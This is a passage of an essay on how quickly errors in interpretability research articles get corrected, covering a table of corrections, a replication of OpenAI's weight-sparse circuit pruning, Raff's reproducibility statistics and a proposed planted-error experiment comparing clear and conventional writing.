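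| Ghost grads work as described | Jan 2024 | Feb 2024 | 31 days | Conerly, Anthropic | Narrowing | Private code |
| Claude refuses once it recognises the request | March 2025 | April 2025 | About 1 month | Chen and Lindsey, Anthropic | Narrowing | New experiment, private model |
| D_rand isolates non-robust features (conventional paper) | 6 May 2019 | 6 Aug 2019 | 92 days | Goh | Narrowing | New experiment |
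| Adversarial examples are not bugs (same paper) | 6 May 2019 | 6 Aug 2019 | 92 days | Nakkiran | Narrowing | New experiment |
| Rare features are an artefact of unknown cause | 4 Oct 2023 | Feb 2024 | About 4 months | Templeton, Batson and Henighan, Anthropic | Clarification | New experiment |
| One early head accounts for the composition | Dec 2021 | Feb–May 2023 | 14–17 months | Olah, Anthropic | Narrowing | Private code |
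| Definition of linear representation | Sept 2022 | July 2024 | 22 months | Olah, Anthropic | Clarification | Text, after an outside paper |
| Synthetic images are the best guide to a unit | 7 Nov 2017 | Oct 2020 | About 35 months | Borowski and colleagues | Narrowing | Experiment with people |
| The robust dataset makes networks robust (conventional paper) | 6 May 2019 | 2023 | Over 4 years | Li and colleagues | Narrowing | New experiment |
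| Eigenvalue size in the momentum footnote | 2017 | None known | About 9 years so far | Nobody | Slip | Text |
| Starting range in a training recipe | Jan 2025 | Undated | Unknown | Conerly and colleagues, Anthropic | Slip | Text |
| Pruned circuits reflect the model's computation (conventional paper) | Nov 2025 | Soon after | Probably months | A research fellow | Narrowing | New experiment |

None of these refutes an article's main claim. The kind of evidence needed to find an error doesn't predict how quickly it is corrected either. Anyone could have found the loose definition of linear representation or the wrong footnote from the text alone, but the definition took 22 months to correct and the footnote is still wrong.

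In most of the quick corrections, someone was already working on the claim. McGrath was replicating the results from a draft, Anthropic's team was using ghost grads, and Chen and Lindsey wanted a baseline for their jailbreak. The exception was Burget, a reader who examined a histogram closely.

### How the choice of dates changes the order

If the paper on adversarial examples were dated from the NeurIPS conference in December 2019 instead of 6 May, the correction time for Goh's and Nakkiran's points would be about minus four months. Gao announced OpenAI's paper on 13 November 2025 under the user name leogao. A preprint followed on 17 November, and the paper was presented as a poster at the ICML conference in 2026. Web articles usually have only one date, so dating conventional papers from the conference would make corrections to web articles look slower by comparison.

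The correction times depend even more on which correction is counted as the first. For feature visualisation, the table counts the October 2020 test of Distill's own method. Counting the Gale study of July 2020 instead would shorten the time to 32 months. Counting Morcos and colleagues' doubts about single units would shorten it to a few months and move the article from near the bottom of the table to the middle. Templeton and colleagues had conceded in their own text that weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were less specific. If an author's caveat counts as a correction, the time for that case drops from two days to zero.

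A first correction can also be wrong. Nanda published the long version of his comment on rare features as *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. If his disagreement with the appendix counts as a correction, it came before February 2024, but Anthropic's later explanation supported the appendix on the main point. Engstrom and colleagues report that some of the 2019 commentators changed their views as they ran experiments, sometimes back and forth, so their conclusions in a June blog post might have differed from those in the August comment.

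Finally, claims from the same article can rank differently. The paper on adversarial examples is in the middle of the table for two claims and near the bottom for a third, although the same people wrote all three in the same style. A ranking of articles instead of claims would therefore depend on which claim one picked.

### A quick challenge to a conventional paper

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to almost everything in the neighbouring layers, which makes its role hard to isolate. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

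They then gave the models 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and individual channels) that could do the task with every other node frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks needs only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes double from single marks, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

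Gao and colleagues gave two reasons to think the circuits were real. The model could still do a task when only the circuit's nodes were working, and it did much worse when they removed only those nodes.

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program then repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. OpenAI had released its models' weights, the finished circuits and code for displaying them. The released code did not include the pruning program, so the researcher wrote one. The main results mostly held up. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model, and the circuits looked interpretable. Four further tests suggested that they could still misrepresent the model:

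1. *A nonsense task.* The researcher asked for a circuit that would continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.
2. *Missing attention.* In the original model, one attention head looked mainly at the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head looked equally at every word, and the circuit worked only because its remaining nodes were almost silent on everything except names.
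3. *Changed roles.* One node responded to male names in the original model and to female names in the circuit.
4. *Wrong predictions.* In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". A circuit can get this right by using Leo's gender, or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. The two rules differ only when both people have the same gender, and the pruning data had no such sentences. The original model was right on 81 percent of them, so it must usually have used the first rule. Pruning often found the second.

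Pruning can create behaviour that the full model doesn't have. Suppose one node raises the score of "is" by 2 after a man's name and another lowers it by 2. In the full model, they cancel out. If the pruning program deletes the second node, the remaining circuit predicts "is" after every man's name. The circuit passes the test of doing the task with few nodes, even though the full model never behaves this way.

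The researcher also found a less obvious reason circuits can look better than they are. A transformer rescales its activations just before the output. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling magnifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can produce an effect that originally took many. When the researcher fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. This is only a partial solution, because it helped the bigger model's circuits predict that model's behaviour on new sentences but made the smaller model's circuits worse at predicting its behaviour.

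These tests narrow the claim about the circuits' faithfulness, but they don't show that OpenAI's own examples are wrong. The researcher set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that replacing them with their average values, as OpenAI did, might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues also had a better test for at least one circuit. That circuit computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to get the depth wrong. The unpruned model did make that mistake.

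*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* continues in the same direction by examining individual weights across all the training data, because a component can do different things on different inputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raises a similar problem with the method behind Anthropic's circuit tracing. In a small logical model whose workings are known, a transcoder can replace a chain of steps with several direct connections. If A causes B and B causes C, the graph may show A causing C directly. The graph would predict the output correctly but omit the intermediate reasoning.

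The OpenAI paper had no interactive article, but it came from a famous laboratory, included working models and addressed a question many people were studying. Its description of pruning was good enough for someone else to implement it. The researcher called the paper recent, which suggests the challenge came months rather than years later.

### Conventional papers that went unchallenged for longer

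The robust dataset is the table's best example of slow correction in a conventional paper. The MIT team had released the dataset in 2019, so unavailable data can't explain the delay.

A larger group of examples comes from recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will want. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) reports that in 2019 Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 papers on neural networks for this purpose and succeeded with only seven. Properly tuned older methods could beat six of those seven. The numbers reported in those six papers could be reproduced, but the conclusion that the new methods were better was doubtful. A reader would not have learned this from running the original code, because the weakness was in the methods chosen for comparison.

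### Raff's 255 attempts

The best statistical evidence on readability comes from *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019), in which Raff reports his attempts to implement the algorithms in 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote his own code for each and excluded any paper whose released code he had looked at before succeeding. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5 percent.

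Of the 26 traits Raff recorded for each paper, readability had the strongest relationship with success. He defined readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he thought his implementation was complete, apart from bugs.

| Readability | Readings needed | Papers reproduced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 45 of 45 | 100% |
| Good | 2 or 3 | 70 of 78 | 90% |
| Ok | 4 or 5 | 33 of 57 | 58% |
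| Low | 6 or more | 14 of 75 | 19% |

The probability of a relationship this strong arising by chance is about 10⁻²⁴, but the definition of readability makes the relationship look stronger than it is. Someone who can't get an algorithm to work will reread the paper repeatedly, which lowers its readability score. Failure can therefore cause a low rating as well as result from unclear writing. A fairer measure would use ratings from people who read the paper before anyone tried to implement it.

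Some of the other traits are less subjective:

| Trait | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| All settings specified | 138 of 192 (72%) | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Authors released code | 92 of 136 (68%) | 70 of 119 (59%) |
| Toy example included | 44 of 72 (61%) | 118 of 183 (64%) |
| Authors answered Raff's email | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

Papers with more equations per page were harder to reproduce. The most readable papers averaged 2.25 equations per page, and the other groups averaged between 3.6 and 3.9. Pseudocode outlines an algorithm in a form halfway between prose and a program. Raff reproduced 82 percent of papers whose pseudocode was nearly a program and 73 percent of those with none, but only 40 percent of those whose pseudocode was a brief list of steps. A short list may look helpful but leave the reader to search the paper for the details.

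Toy examples and figures that explain an idea are typical of Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread. Raff had expected both to help, but neither was significantly related to reproduction success or to his readability scores. However, the papers he studied were ordinary ones, and he did not measure interactive figures. Success also did not differ significantly between papers with and without released code, but Raff deliberately avoided the code, so this result doesn't show how much it helps people who use it.

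The email result is striking, but authors who reply may also write more carefully, and a reply may encourage the reader to keep trying. Raff thought the result supported publishing papers that authors can update in response to questions, and gave Distill's website as an example.

### How long reproduction took

Raff had spent four and a half years, on and off, reproducing one of the papers, and thought it misleading to count only successes and failures. So in the 2020 study he analyzed how long successful reproduction took, using *survival analysis*, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. He could find start and end dates for 90 of the 162 successes. Half of these took less than about 54 days, but the average was 219 days because a few took years.

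Survival analysis can include the papers Raff never reproduced. Their final times are unknown but must be longer than the time he had already spent, just as the momentum footnote's correction time must be longer than about nine years. Statisticians call such cases *censored*. Raff had no record of how long he had worked on these papers, so he assumed the average of 219 days for each. Using the median instead gave similar results.

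His main model was

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where λ is the chance of success at time t for a paper not yet reproduced, λ₀ is a baseline that can change over time, each x is a trait of the paper, and each β is the strength of that trait's effect. A trait with exp(β) = 2 doubles the chance of success at every moment.

For readability, exp(β) was 4.46 for "excellent" papers, 2.70 for "good", 0.85 for "ok" and 0.27 for "low". If the baseline chance of reproduction were a constant 1 percent a day, the average wait would be 100 days at baseline, about 22 days for an excellent paper and about 370 for one with low readability. Raff describes his figures as changes in reproduction time, but this is exact only if the baseline is constant.

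The estimate for released code was 1.52, with a rough 95 percent range of 0.8 to 2.8, so the study doesn't show whether releasing code helped. For excellent readability, the range was about 2.1 to 9.2. Raff cautions that the usual significance tests are not strictly valid for this model.

A second, more flexible model also ranked readability among the most important traits. Unlike the first model, it found that papers with no equations took longer to reproduce, and that up to about five per page helped. More than one graph per page slightly increased the time. Raff suspected that graphs were less useful than their authors hoped, perhaps because a table gives an exact number to aim for.

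Raff did all the reproductions himself, mostly for his own software library, and chose papers that interested him. He measured calendar time, which includes holidays and time spent on other projects. He estimated that a better study with 125 participants, each working for eight years, would take a thousand years of human effort.

Reproducing a paper is also different from finding its errors. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false, and he attributed most failures to unclear notation or missing steps or settings. His studies therefore support only part of the argument for clear writing. A clear description probably helps a reader get far enough to test a claim, as it did with OpenAI's pruning method, but the studies don't show whether it helps the reader notice a mistake. Raff's measure would not have detected the weak comparisons in the recommendation papers, since he counted a paper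 as reproduced if he got the results it reported.

### Errors that nobody has reported

A list of corrections leaves out uncorrected errors, and there are probably many. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Of 316 problems it flagged, 263 (83 percent) were genuine. Mistakes in mathematics and formulas were the most common. The number of mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose over the years, even when the program checked only the first ten pages of each paper. The program misses some mistakes, so the true totals are probably higher.

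Undetected errors can reverse a comparison of correction times. Suppose 100 clear articles and 100 plain ones each contain one error. Readers find 90 of the errors in the clear articles, after an average of 12 months. They find only 20 in the plain articles, all within three months, because nobody reads them after that. The average correction time would then be shorter for the plain articles, although 80 of their errors remain uncorrected. Survival analysis would account for this, but only for errors that somebody knows about.

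The table has the same bias. Most of its rows are there because somebody published a correction. It includes the momentum footnote only because somebody happened to find an error in a well-known article. Nobody has searched a matching set of plain papers as carefully.

### Two ways to win readers

Even with a complete list of errors, readership would be a problem. If each reader independently has a probability p of spotting an error, the chance that at least one of n readers spots it is

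1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, this formula gives a 63 percent chance that somebody spots the error among 1,000 readers, as above, but only 18 percent among 200. If 100 people read an article every day, somebody spots the error after about 10 days on average. With 20 readers a day, it takes about 50 days. The more popular article is therefore corrected five times sooner, although both are equally clear.

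It would be wrong simply to remove the effect of readership, because some people read an article *because* it is clear. Those readers are part of what clear writing achieves. Readers who come because a famous laboratory published the article are not. In the following example, clarity doubles the number of readers and fame multiplies it by five, while each reader's chance of spotting the error stays at 0.001:

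| | Plain article | Clear article |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown laboratory | 200 readers, 18% | 400 readers, 33% |
| Famous laboratory | 1,000 readers, 63% | 2,000 readers, 86% |

The clear article from the famous laboratory and the plain one from the unknown laboratory differ by 68 percentage points, but clarity by itself adds 15 points for the unknown laboratory and 23 for the famous one. Comparing articles with equal numbers of readers would show no effect, since clarity works here only by attracting readers.

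Most of the cases in the table are clear articles from famous laboratories. The OpenAI paper adds a conventional article, also from a famous laboratory. Separating the effect of clarity from the effect of fame would also require clear articles by unknown authors, and a count of how many people read them.

### Planting errors on purpose

An experiment could avoid most of these problems by using errors that the researchers had planted. Litvak (2026) did this in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers to compare AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

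The seven missed errors are a reminder that the readership formula assumes that readers are independent. If readers with similar training share blind spots, a larger audience helps much less. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have raised its score by objecting to everything.

To test clear writing, researchers could start with several sound but little-known results and write each one up twice. One version would be a conventional paper, and the other an explanatory article with the same claims, equations and data. They would plant the same errors in both:

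- a wrong factor in a formula;
- a figure that contradicts the text;
- a conclusion broader than its evidence;
- a missing setting that a replicator would need;
- a bug in the program that leaves the text correct.

They would then assign readers at random to one version. Half of each group would also get the code, and half would see the name of a famous laboratory while the rest saw no name. Random assignment would keep polished writing from being linked to famous authors or released code, as it often is in the real cases. Readers without the code could not find the program's bug from either version, so if they reported it more often with one version, something would be wrong with the experiment.

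The researchers should record false alarms and the time each reader spent. A polished article might hold people's attention for twice as long but make them less suspicious, and the total number of errors found wouldn't show either effect. They should also ask readers to review the article without telling them how many errors it contains, since people who know there are five will keep looking until they have five.

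If readers spotted a given error 20 percent of the time in the plain version and 30 percent in the clear one, the study would need about 290 readers per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing several errors on each reader would reduce that number somewhat. AI reviewers could help choose errors that are neither obvious nor impossible to spot, but they would be poor substitutes for human readers, because an elegant diagram may not affect a program's judgement the way it affects a person's.

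Such an experiment would measure what people do once they are reading. To learn how many extra readers clarity attracts, the researchers could publish new results without planted errors, again in two versions. They could announce them under titles and names that did not reveal the style, and show each visitor one version at random. They could then count, for each version, how many visitors finished it, shared it, opened the code or reported a real mistake.
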